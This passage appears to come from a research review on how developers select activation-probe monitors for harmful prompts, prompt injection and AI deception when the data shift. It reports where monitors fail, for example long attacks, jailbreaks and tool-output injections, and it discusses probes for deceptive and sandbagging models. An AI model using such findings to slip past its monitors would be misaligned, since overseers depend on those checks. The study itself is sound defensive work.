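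In the full pool of 12 designs trained on short prompts, the same calculation picks the AlphaEvolve design, which came second on the complete test. So the calculation could still have led to a good choice without the long prompts, provided that this design was in the pool. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The score used to find this design left out jailbreaks and long harmless prompts but apparently included long attacks, which may be why the design handles long attacks well.

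The rolling attention probe's low miss rate is not evidence for validation either, because Kramár and colleagues chose that design after comparing test results. They passed over a version with a slightly lower test error because its results were less certain. The differences among the top designs were not statistically significant.

They also compared the designs on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news, with training and test data from the same source. In these tests the attention probe had the highest median AUROC, at 0.983, and the rolling attention probe scored 0.979. The attention probe fell to sixth of 12 under the shifts in the cyberattack test.

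We could match ten designs across the two sets of results, and the rank correlation was about 0.1. The design with the lowest test error on cyberattacks came eighth of the ten on the public datasets. This suggests that shift changes the order of designs a great deal, although the task and the monitored model changed too. Nine of the ten designs were also within 0.014 of one another on the public datasets, so their order there may be mostly noise.

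### Choosing among deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested how stable a ranking of deception probes is when the labels come from the target data. They trained 16 probes, each with a pair of instructions for a different kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or outright lying. They split each of their ten test datasets in half at random, found the best probe on one half, and checked its rank on the other. They repeated this ten times per dataset.

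The probe that won on one half also won on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and placed in the top three 67% of the time. The rank correlation between the halves averaged 0.69. On a dataset of instructed lies, the same probe won every time. On one part of the MASK benchmark, where all the probes did poorly, the correlation was only 0.20.

This is oracle selection, because both halves come from the same dataset. It shows that labels from the target data can identify good probes with some reliability, but not that a ranking on one kind of deception holds for another.

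A second result comes closer to validation on shifted data. Natarajan and colleagues took 50 labelled examples from each of three of the ten datasets, chose the probe that did best on them, and tested it on all ten datasets, excluding those examples. Its mean AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the standard Apollo-style probe. Using each dataset's own labels to choose the best probe for it gave 0.797.

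Selecting probes on the shared validation set gave about 30% of the improvement available from oracle selection. The oracle score of 0.797 is somewhat inflated, since those probes were chosen and scored on the same examples. The shared validation set's score of 0.721 may also be higher than a developer could expect on entirely new kinds of deception, because the validation examples came from three of the test datasets.

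If a developer knows what kind of deception to expect, labels may matter less. Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception and tested the probe trained for that kind on it. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. The test sets favoured this approach, though, because they made each one by prompting a model to deceive in exactly the way the matching probe was meant to detect.

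### Labels, cost and reuse

With 18 datasets, leave-one-dataset-out validation requires 18 training runs per configuration instead of one. The extra runs take little compute for linear probes, since a developer can store the activations and reuse them. For fine-tuned language models, the extra training could make the method impractical.

Getting enough labelled examples is usually the harder part. By the bound in the first section, 10,000 validation examples are enough to estimate the accuracy of 100 monitors to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With 200 examples, the margin is 14 points. A small shifted set can reveal that a probe misses 88% of long attacks, but it can't reliably distinguish a probe that misses 3% from one that misses 5%. One sensible use is to reject candidates that fail badly on the shifted set, then rank the rest on a larger set of ordinary data.

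A developer with few labels also has to decide which shifts to cover. In the ProbeDrift experiments, held-out scores ranked probes better when the training data came from the same kind of task than when it came from a different one. This is a reason to use scarce labels for large changes, such as a new task or much longer prompts.

Once a developer has labelled shifted data, training on them may help more than validating on them. When Kramár and colleagues trained the attention probe on long prompts, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 88% to 1.3%. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of the long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory. But training on shifted examples is not always enough. Some of the models that Rubachev and colleagues tested make predictions by reading labelled examples directly. Adding shifted examples improved these models' predictions,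 but their performance on shifted data still fell as the amount of older data grew.

Any validation set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs on the same validation data. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early improvement came from lucky seeds, and the final designs beat the original attention probe by less on the test data than on the validation data. They reduced the problem by averaging several seeds for each design. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest limiting how many times anyone may consult the data, or adding random noise to each reported score so that small differences can't guide the search.

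Choosing among rules for selecting a monitor can also lead to overfitting. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) separates choosing a configuration from developing the rule that chooses it, and tests a rule on datasets that were not used to develop it. A monitor developer who tries pooled validation, leave-one-dataset-out validation and validation on a shifted set, then keeps whichever gave the best test result, has used the test data for selection. An unbiased estimate of performance then requires data from another source that has not been used. Even those data will not include every shift, because attackers who adapt to a monitor create shifts that no fixed dataset contains.

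## Would choosing by the worst group do better?

Choosing by the worst group can find a less fragile monitor if the developer knows which groups matter and has enough labelled examples of each. In experiments with image and text classifiers, those chosen by average accuracy scored 10 to 24 percentage points lower on the worst group than those chosen by worst-group accuracy. There is much less evidence on monitors. When we re-score Fomin's probes by their worst dataset, the choice changes in two of three pools, but in one of those the difference is too small to trust.

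### Groups and the worst-group score

The standard example is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is a shortcut because it usually matches the bird. Each combination of bird and background is a group, with these numbers of training images:

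| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would label 95% of these images correctly but get every waterbird on land wrong. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (accuracy on group *g*)

Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies. If a shift changes only how common each group is, accuracy therefore can't fall below that of the worst group, but it can if the examples within a group change.

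In the two-signal model, suppose a developer splits the validation data by whether the shortcut has flipped. Each monitor's worst-group accuracy is then its accuracy on the flipped examples, so choosing by worst-group accuracy picks the monitor at 0°. This holds even if only 1% of the data is flipped, as long as there are enough flipped examples to measure accuracy on them. Choosing by average accuracy picks the same monitor only if more than 31% of the data is flipped.

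### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of the group where it is highest. Sagawa and colleagues' version gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that the group's examples count more in the network's next update.

They tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, a network has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the shortcut because few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, it has to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

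| Dataset and regularisation | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
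| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example, including the rare ones. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had little to prioritise. The networks had memorised the rare examples, which did not help them with new ones. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping early, prevented this memorising. The networks then made some errors in training, and group DRO kept those errors from being concentrated in the rare group.

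On Waterbirds, adding regularisation to ordinary training without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% or 6.7%, depending on the type of regularisation, while average accuracy fell by less than four points.

We can treat the networks for each dataset as a candidate pool and choose the one with the highest average accuracy. On CelebA, this picks the network given ordinary training with a strong penalty, whose worst-group accuracy is 16 points below the pool's mean and 50 points below the best. The rank correlation between average and worst-group accuracy is about −0.6, so this looks like reversed ranking. But on Waterbirds, the same rule picks a network whose worst-group accuracy is 21 points above the pool's mean and 9 points below the best. The pools contain only six networks each, and half of those were trained specifically to protect the worst group.

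### The selection rule mattered more than the training method

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of training and selection. They compared seven training methods on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, with 50 random settings for each method and dataset. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, then chose again by average accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, for three of the methods.

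| Training method | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary, on equal-sized groups | 68.4% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Changing only the selection rule raised the result of ordinary training by 15.6 points, compared with 7.7 points from changing only the training method to group DRO. The second method in the table discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. This method came within two points of group DRO and trained seven times faster.

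Idrissi and colleagues chose and judged the networks by the same measure, which explains some of the advantage of worst-group selection. They also used benchmarks with known shortcuts and large differences in group size. The results show how much a developer can lose by ignoring a group that matters, but not how often a real pool of classifiers has such a group.

### Choosing without group labels

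Validation data often have class labels but no group labels. A developer can then select by worst-class accuracy, which for a monitor is the lower of its accuracy on harmful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Change is Hard*, across 20 training methods and 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with oracle selection by worst-group accuracy on the test data. The table shows each rule's regret in percentage points.

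| Selection rule | Six datasets, average | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | CivilComments | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 1.9 |

Much of this benefit seems to come from handling rare classes well. Choosing by overall accuracy lost between 13.7 and 30.9 points on the four datasets that Yang and colleagues classed as having imbalanced classes, and 1.9 and 5.1 points on the other two. When positive cases are rare, a classifier can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. Choosing by worst-class accuracy rules out such a classifier.

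Monitor developers already deal with part of this problem when they set a threshold by its false-alarm rate and then compare detection rates, so switching to worst-class accuracy would probably help them less than the table suggests.

Worst-class accuracy can also miss a shortcut completely. On the Waterbirds training mix, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds right, so its worst-class accuracy is 95% even though its worst-group accuracy is zero.

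Later work has reduced the need for group labels without removing it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several methods that train without group labels, but still uses those labels to choose the final version of every network. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy instead when group labels are missing.

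In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), choosing by average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% for the version that used group labels. The paper suggests that choosing by average accuracy works when the validation data represent the test data, but monitor developers can seldom count on that.

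Other researchers try to find the groups automatically. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the inputs of a fully trained network. The network's predictions changed far more often on examples that went against the shortcut, probably because it had memorised them individually. Rebalancing the training data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) infers groups too, and also tunes its settings by the worst score among them.

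Inferred groups can be badly wrong, though. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested a tool that clusters examples by the parts of the image that influenced the classifier. The tool worked well when the shortcut was background brightness, but when it was gender in photographs of faces, the tool often grouped the photographs by background colour instead. In one dataset with a faint watermark, only 20% of the examples the tool assigned to a rare group belonged there.

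There is also no single best training method. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

### What the groups might be for a monitor

A monitor developer could group prompts by attack family, language, length or source. Kramár and colleagues list nine kinds of error for their cyberattack probes. They separate errors on attacks from errors on harmless prompts, then divide each by length, number of turns and whether the prompt is a jailbreak. They combine the errors into a weighted average instead of taking the worst.

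This weighting can hide a severe failure, such as the attention probe's on long attacks. If we rank the four designs trained on short prompts by their worst error across four groups (short attacks, long attacks, short harmless prompts and long harmless prompts), the attention probe comes last, although its weighted error was only a point above the best design's. The rolling attention probe comes first, with a worst error of 8.6%. But the validation data contained no long prompts, so a worst-group rule could not have compared the designs on them.

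The choice of attack family matters in the same way. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) found that the safeguard that looked most worth keeping in tests with one family of attacks also had the results that varied most from one family to another.

Broad groups can hide a monitor's weak spots. At its default threshold, Fomin's linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught at least 67% of attacks of every type. It caught 70% of direct harmful requests, but that figure combines a high detection rate on AdvBench with a much lower one on HarmBench. A developer who grouped prompts by attack type would not see the lower rate.

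### Re-scoring Fomin's probes

Fomin compared three probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B using datasets left out of training. We can re-score them from the published accuracy on each dataset:

| Score on left-out datasets | Linear | Neural network | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.912 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Average accuracy, each dataset counted equally | 80.6% | 79.7% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on the worst dataset | 42.8% | 44.8% | 26.1% |
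| Average accuracy on the three worst datasets | 53.9% | 45.4% | 34.7% |
| Attacks caught in the all-attack datasets | 75.4% | 66.3% | 62.9% |

The linear probe does best on every measure except the score on the worst dataset, where the neural network is two points ahead. That dataset is HarmBench for both probes, and it has 400 prompts, so the gap is 8 prompts. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so choosing by the worst dataset cannot separate these two probes. It can rule out the sparse-autoencoder probe, whose worst dataset is BIPIA, which has 15,000 prompts.

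The last row is also a worst-class score for the single-class datasets, because all three probes labelled about 93% of the prompts in the all-harmless datasets correctly. The linear probe is clearly best by that score. The neural network's weakness is easier to see in the three-dataset average. The network scored below 46% on three datasets, including LLMail, a collection of nearly 10,000 email attacks, where the linear probe scored 71%.

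Fomin's results for Llama-3.3-70B show a difference too large to be noise. The candidates were a linear probe at a middle layer, another at the final layer, and a sparse-autoencoder probe. Their average accuracies were 83.0%, 82.5% and 81.2% respectively, but the ranking reversed on their worst datasets, where their accuracies were 28.7%, 42.1% and 47.0%. The middle-layer probe missed 71% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, while the sparse-autoencoder probe caught all of them. InjecAgent makes up about 1% of the prompts, so these misses hardly affected the average.

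Even here, the choice depends on how many of each probe's worst datasets we count. If we average each probe's results on its three worst datasets, the final-layer probe comes first, with 51.8%.

Fomin tested a third pool, made up of linear probes at seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama-3.1-8B. Ranking these probes by their worst dataset gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. BIPIA and LLMail are among both the largest and the hardest datasets, so they strongly affect both scores.

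These comparisons show when the rules disagree, but finding out which rule chooses better would require further datasets that weren't used to make the choice.

### Groups with only one class

Most of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. AUROC is undefined on such a dataset, and accuracy at a fixed threshold can mislead, since a monitor that flags everything scores 100% on every group of attacks.

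In Fomin's tests, a prompt-injection detector released by the company Deepset flagged most prompts, whether or not they were attacks. It caught at least 96.6% of attacks in every category, while the linear probe caught 67% in its worst category, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. If harmless prompts count as another group, the detector's worst score drops to 17.6% and the probe has the better worst-group score.

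Adding harmless groups does not fully solve the problem, because a plain minimum treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. A monitor that catches 80% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless prompts would beat one that catches 75% and flags 1%. A developer could instead fix the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and choose the monitor with the largest value of

min over attack groups of (detection rate), with the false-alarm rate at most α in every harmless group

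This condition can be hard to meet. At the default threshold, the linear probe flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails but only 0.4% of the Dolly prompts. A threshold strict enough for Enron would lower detection everywhere.

Separate thresholds would avoid that drawback where the system can identify a prompt's group, as it can with length or language but not with attack family. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) offers some indirect support. It studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels, and finds that calibration does more than robust training to ensure that the set contains the right label for the worst group.

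### Small groups and unnamed groups

The lowest of several noisy group scores tends to fall below the true minimum, and this bias grows with the number of groups. Suppose a monitor catches exactly 90% of attacks in each of 20 groups, and the developer tests it on 50 attacks from each. The lowest observed score will average about 81%. A monitor that catches every attack in 19 groups but only 82% in the last would have about the same lowest score.

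Selection also becomes erratic when groups are very small. In Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, each rare group had only two validation examples. On one face dataset, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with inferred labels, many of which were wrong. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable selection.

Averaging the few worst groups makes the score less noisy but hides a failure confined to one of them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for cases where the source of the data acts as a shortcut, includes a training method based on a similar compromise. The method minimises a chosen quantile of the losses across sources, which lies between the average and the worst case. A developer could use the same quantile to choose among monitors.

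More data per group does not help with a group nobody has identified. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a method with high worst-group accuracy on CelebA lost about 35 points when the kinds of examples in the rare group changed. Yang and colleagues found that methods for improving worst-group accuracy did not help when the test groups were absent from training.

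New kinds of attack create the same difficulty for monitors. Waterbirds has at least 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so developers can give them more weight in training and measure accuracy on them in validation. Fomin's test datasets were absent from training, and reweighting by dataset or attack type did not help on them.

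## Would preferring simpler or more interpretable monitors help?

Preferring simpler monitors can help when some candidates have fitted more noise than others. It protects much less against shortcuts, because a shortcut may be the simplest thing to learn. In experiments on probes, the result depended on what researchers meant by "simple". Choosing a few directions by their apparent meaning improved one deception probe, while choosing the same number by size did not. Probes built on interpretable features have mostly done no better than ordinary probes under distribution shift.

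### The argument and the reply

A monitor with few adjustable parameters is less able to fit accidents of its training data. For example, given 2,000 training conversations, a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can generally reproduce any of the 2^2000 possible sets of labels. A linear probe that reads 10 fixed directions can reproduce only about 2^81 of them, by a standard counting theorem. If the smaller probe fits the data well, the fit is very unlikely to be luck.

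Testing on held-out data already catches much of the overfitting to accidents of the training sample, because those accidents do not recur in new examples. When monitors have equal held-out scores, choosing the simplest helps only if simplicity has some further benefit. It might favour probes with fewer small weights on irrelevant features. Sanyal and colleagues showed that such weights can cause errors after a distribution shift.

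The main objection comes from research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy that feature allows. In one experiment, each example combined 50 features. One feature needed only a single cut to separate the classes, but with at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 predicted the label perfectly, but needed several cuts because the classes alternated in seven bands along it.

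Shah and colleagues trained small networks on these data and chose the training settings by validation accuracy. The chosen networks scored about 95% on test data. Randomising the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomising the other 49 made no difference. The same networks reached 100% when trained on data without the simple feature. The search over settings had produced no network that used the better features, so a different selection rule would not have helped.

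These data were artificial, and Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real shortcuts are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, when one group's examples are more complex for a model than another's.

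Shah and colleagues' definition makes all the features available to a linear probe equally simple, because each needs only one cut. A feature's strength may play a similar role to simplicity. In the Redwood-assisted experiment, probes mostly learned whichever feature changed the activations more.

### Four meanings of "simple"

A developer who wants a simple probe could mean any of these:

- The probe is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of activations.
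- Training penalised large weights heavily.
- The probe reads only a few directions in the space of activations.
- The weights are just the average activations of positive examples minus the average activations of negative ones.

A probe can be simple in one way and complex in another. A probe based on the difference between class averages usually uses thousands of activations, while one that uses only ten directions may have no penalty on its weights.

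Whether a probe is linear is a weak guide to its robustness. Fomin's linear probe beat a neural network on left-out datasets, but the simplest linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed almost all long attacks, and Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can be less robust than more complex ones. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared logistic regression with a probe that also uses products of pairs of activations, testing both on four parts of Liars' Bench. Logistic regression had the higher average AUROC on a Mistral model, 0.47 against 0.42, but the lower one on Gemma-2-27B, 0.50 against 0.56. All four averages are close to chance, so they are weak evidence for preferring either design.

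### How much to regularise

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how a penalty on the weights changes what a probe reads. They studied probes that predict a quantity by least squares. They divided the activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

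λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component with very little variance can get a large weight from a tiny chance covariance. With 8,000 examples and λ = 10,000, λ/*n* is 1.25, so a component with a variance of 0.0001 keeps about 1/12,500 of its weight, while one with a variance of 4 keeps 76%.

Emneby and colleagues tested such probes on Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's birth year, and on a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. They changed the activations along each probe's direction and measured how far the model's output was from the output that change should have produced. They chose λ to minimize this second error.

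| Model and probe | Prediction error, held-out data | Output error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.0004 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer, penalty | 0.0049 | 0.002 |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.38 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, penalty | 0.28 | 7.1 |

On Llama, the penalised probe scores better on held-out data. On the small transformer, the unpenalised probe scores better by a factor of about ten, even though changing the activations along its direction had almost no effect on the output. Testing on held-out data cannot show whether the model uses a direction that reliably predicts the target.

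The intervention error on Llama rose again when λ was too large, so a heavier penalty is not always better. The experiments also don't show whether the penalised probes would predict better after a shift. The theory covers least-squares regression, whereas most safety probes are logistic classifiers.

### The difference between class means

As the regularisation strength λ grows, each weight becomes proportional to its component's covariance with the target. If the target is a two-valued label, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the class means. Least squares therefore gives a difference-in-means probe in the limit of extreme regularisation.

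If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes, and Σ is the covariance within each class, the two kinds of probe have these weights:

difference in means: *w* = μ₊ − μ₋

logistic regression: *w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The second formula holds for normally distributed classes with the same covariance and plenty of data. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on noisy features and raises it on precise ones. In the two-signal model, both features have the same noise, so both probes have an angle of 33.7° and the simpler one relies on the shortcut just as much. The probes differ if we change the standard deviation of the shortcut's noise and leave everything else alone:

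| Noise in the shortcut | Logistic regression, held-out | Logistic regression, after the flip | Difference in means, held-out | Difference in means, after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 24.2% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 75.6% | 96.4% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 69.1% |

Logistic regression puts a lot of weight on a precise shortcut, so a difference-in-means probe is much safer in that case. When the shortcut is noisy, logistic regression is safer, because the difference in means ignores noise. A developer who does not know which kind of shortcut the data contain cannot use this argument to choose between the two probes.

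In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared difference-in-means probes with logistic regression on simple true and false statements about, for example, which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. They trained the probes on one or two kinds of statement and tested them on the others. Difference-in-means probes were less accurate than logistic regression on the smallest Llama-2 model and about equally accurate on the two larger models.

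In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. In one addition task, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high if the prompt names Bob. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with prompts naming Alice, then tested whether the probes still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones on hard questions with prompts naming Bob.

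A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.53, while one trained and tested on correct answers under Alice's name had an AUROC of 0.87. The difference in means closed 69% of the gap between these scores, and logistic regression closed 68%. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the formula with Σ⁻¹ directly, closed 60%.

The difference-in-means probes had relatively poor AUROCs on data like their training data, so a developer choosing by held-out score would tend to reject them. In this case, the developer would have lost almost nothing by doing so. The probes' ranking also depended on how Mallen and colleagues had fine-tuned the models. When they updated all the weights instead of a small added set, logistic regression closed 63% of the gap and difference in means closed 57%.

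They also compared held-out and transferred scores across layers and models. A higher held-out AUROC strongly predicted better transfer for two methods that need almost no labels and look for a direction on which a statement and its negation disagree. However, both methods closed only 54% of the gap. Supervised probes with good held-out scores varied much more in how well they transferred.

Later results on deception are less favourable to class means. On the Mistral model, Moustafa and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.41 for the difference in means and 0.47 for logistic regression. Both averages are below 0.5, so neither probe would have made a usable detector overall. The gap was wider at the deeper of two layers on a game in which the model tries to pass as something it is not, where the difference in means scored 0.44 and logistic regression scored 0.84.

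### Preferring an early layer

A layer's position can also serve as a kind of simplicity. Mallen and colleagues found that probes at late layers sometimes followed what the model was about to say instead of the truth, whereas probes at middle layers usually tracked the truth. They therefore proposed taking the "Earliest Informative Layer", the first layer *l* that satisfies

AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

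All these AUROCs come from held-out data of the same kind as the training data. If the best layer scores 0.98, the rule picks the earliest layer that scores at least 0.956. It therefore uses held-out scores to exclude uninformative layers, but not to choose among the good ones. Mallen and colleagues designed the rule after seeing that middle layers transferred better, so their results are not an independent test of it.

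The rule can lead to a bad choice when the training task is too easy. For the deception probe that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt, it would probably have led to layer 4 or an earlier one. Layer 4 did much worse than layer 22 on the persona test, though it did better on the brackets test.

Moustafa and colleagues compared layers at 20% and 66% of the Mistral model's depth. Logistic regression did better at the later layer on two parts of Liars' Bench, with AUROC rising from 0.40 to 0.56 on one of them. On a third part, AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.31, and on the fourth it was below 0.15 at both layers. These mixed results give little support to a general preference for early or late layers.

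### A few directions, chosen by meaning

Yoo and Skapars tested whether a probe transfers better if it reads only a few directions. Their training set had 231 role-play responses, 59 honest and 172 deceptive. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on these responses and kept the 100 principal components with the most variance. They then tested probes on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging.

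To find out how good a small set of components could be, a search added one at a time, always the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. The weights were fitted only to role-play labels, and the result was scored on target examples that the search had not used. The search stopped at 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
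|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With the right components, a probe trained only on role-play nearly matched one trained on the target data. The original probe already scored 0.874 on the second insider-trading dataset, where the model has to confirm or deny having used the tip, so there was little room for improvement.

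A probe restricted to the components that the role-play probe weighted most transferred only about as well as one that used all the activations. The 15 components that the role-play probe weighted most had a median rank of 8 by variance, while those that the search chose had median ranks of 62 for the insider-trading report and 46 for sandbagging. Taking the same number of components in order of variance did far worse than the search on both datasets, so using few directions does not by itself explain the improvement.

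The search needs target labels, so, like oracle selection, it serves only as a reference and can't be used in practice. Yoo and Skapars also tried a rule that doesn't need them. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values and asked it to describe the contrast. They also asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

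This rule closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search on the insider-trading report, and 25% on sandbagging. It also did much better than the 19 components with the most variance on both datasets. The remaining 81 components did worse than the chosen 19 on all three datasets, which is evidence that the language model's ratings were informative.

One component with the top rating contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. GPT-5-mini gave a 3 to another component, which contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of project status, although the search had used it for both the insider-trading report and sandbagging, so the ratings were only a partial guide. The evidence also comes from one model and one small training set, and an AUROC of 0.662 on sandbagging is still poor. Without held-out role-play scores for each set of components, we cannot tell whether ordinary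 validation would have preferred the original probe.

### Sparse-autoencoder probes

A sparse autoencoder provides a list of features that a developer can inspect, so a probe built on a few of them should be easier to check for shortcuts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested such probes on 113 classification tasks. They first used validation AUROC to choose among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They then added sparse-autoencoder probes to the pool and chose again by the same measure.

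Adding interpretable candidates, in this case sparse-autoencoder probes, to the pool did not help, even without distribution shift. Validation selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. These probes also had no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test data in eight tasks, for example by translating it or altering people's names. The validation data no longer represented the test data, so they could not use it to choose fairly between methods. Instead, they compared one fixed sparse-autoencoder probe with logistic regression. Logistic regression often generalised better.

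One task was to recognise text that mentions a living room. A single sparse-autoencoder feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary test data but 0.64 after translation into French. It responded most to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. A language model had described the best-ranked feature for this task as detecting mentions of living rooms, which was sensible but did not show that the feature worked mainly in English.

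Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised AUROC after the shift by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that a third task needed all eight original features. They think shortcuts were not the main reason these probes failed, because the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

Reading the sparse autoencoder's features did expose a flaw in one dataset. A feature that separated AI-written from human-written text responded mostly to punctuation, and the AI-written examples ended in a full stop more often. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the flaw by looking at the words on which an ordinary logistic probe scored highest, so a developer does not need a sparse autoencoder for this kind of check.

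Other comparisons gave mixed results. Judged by its score on its worst dataset, Fomin's sparse-autoencoder probe was the best on Llama-3.3-70B, but it did worst on the smaller Llama. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's features can be used to tell if a question is answerable. The best sparse-autoencoder features were about 80% accurate on familiar data, compared with 90% for linear probes, and results on new datasets varied widely. On deception, Moustafa and colleagues found little difference between sparse features and ordinary activations.

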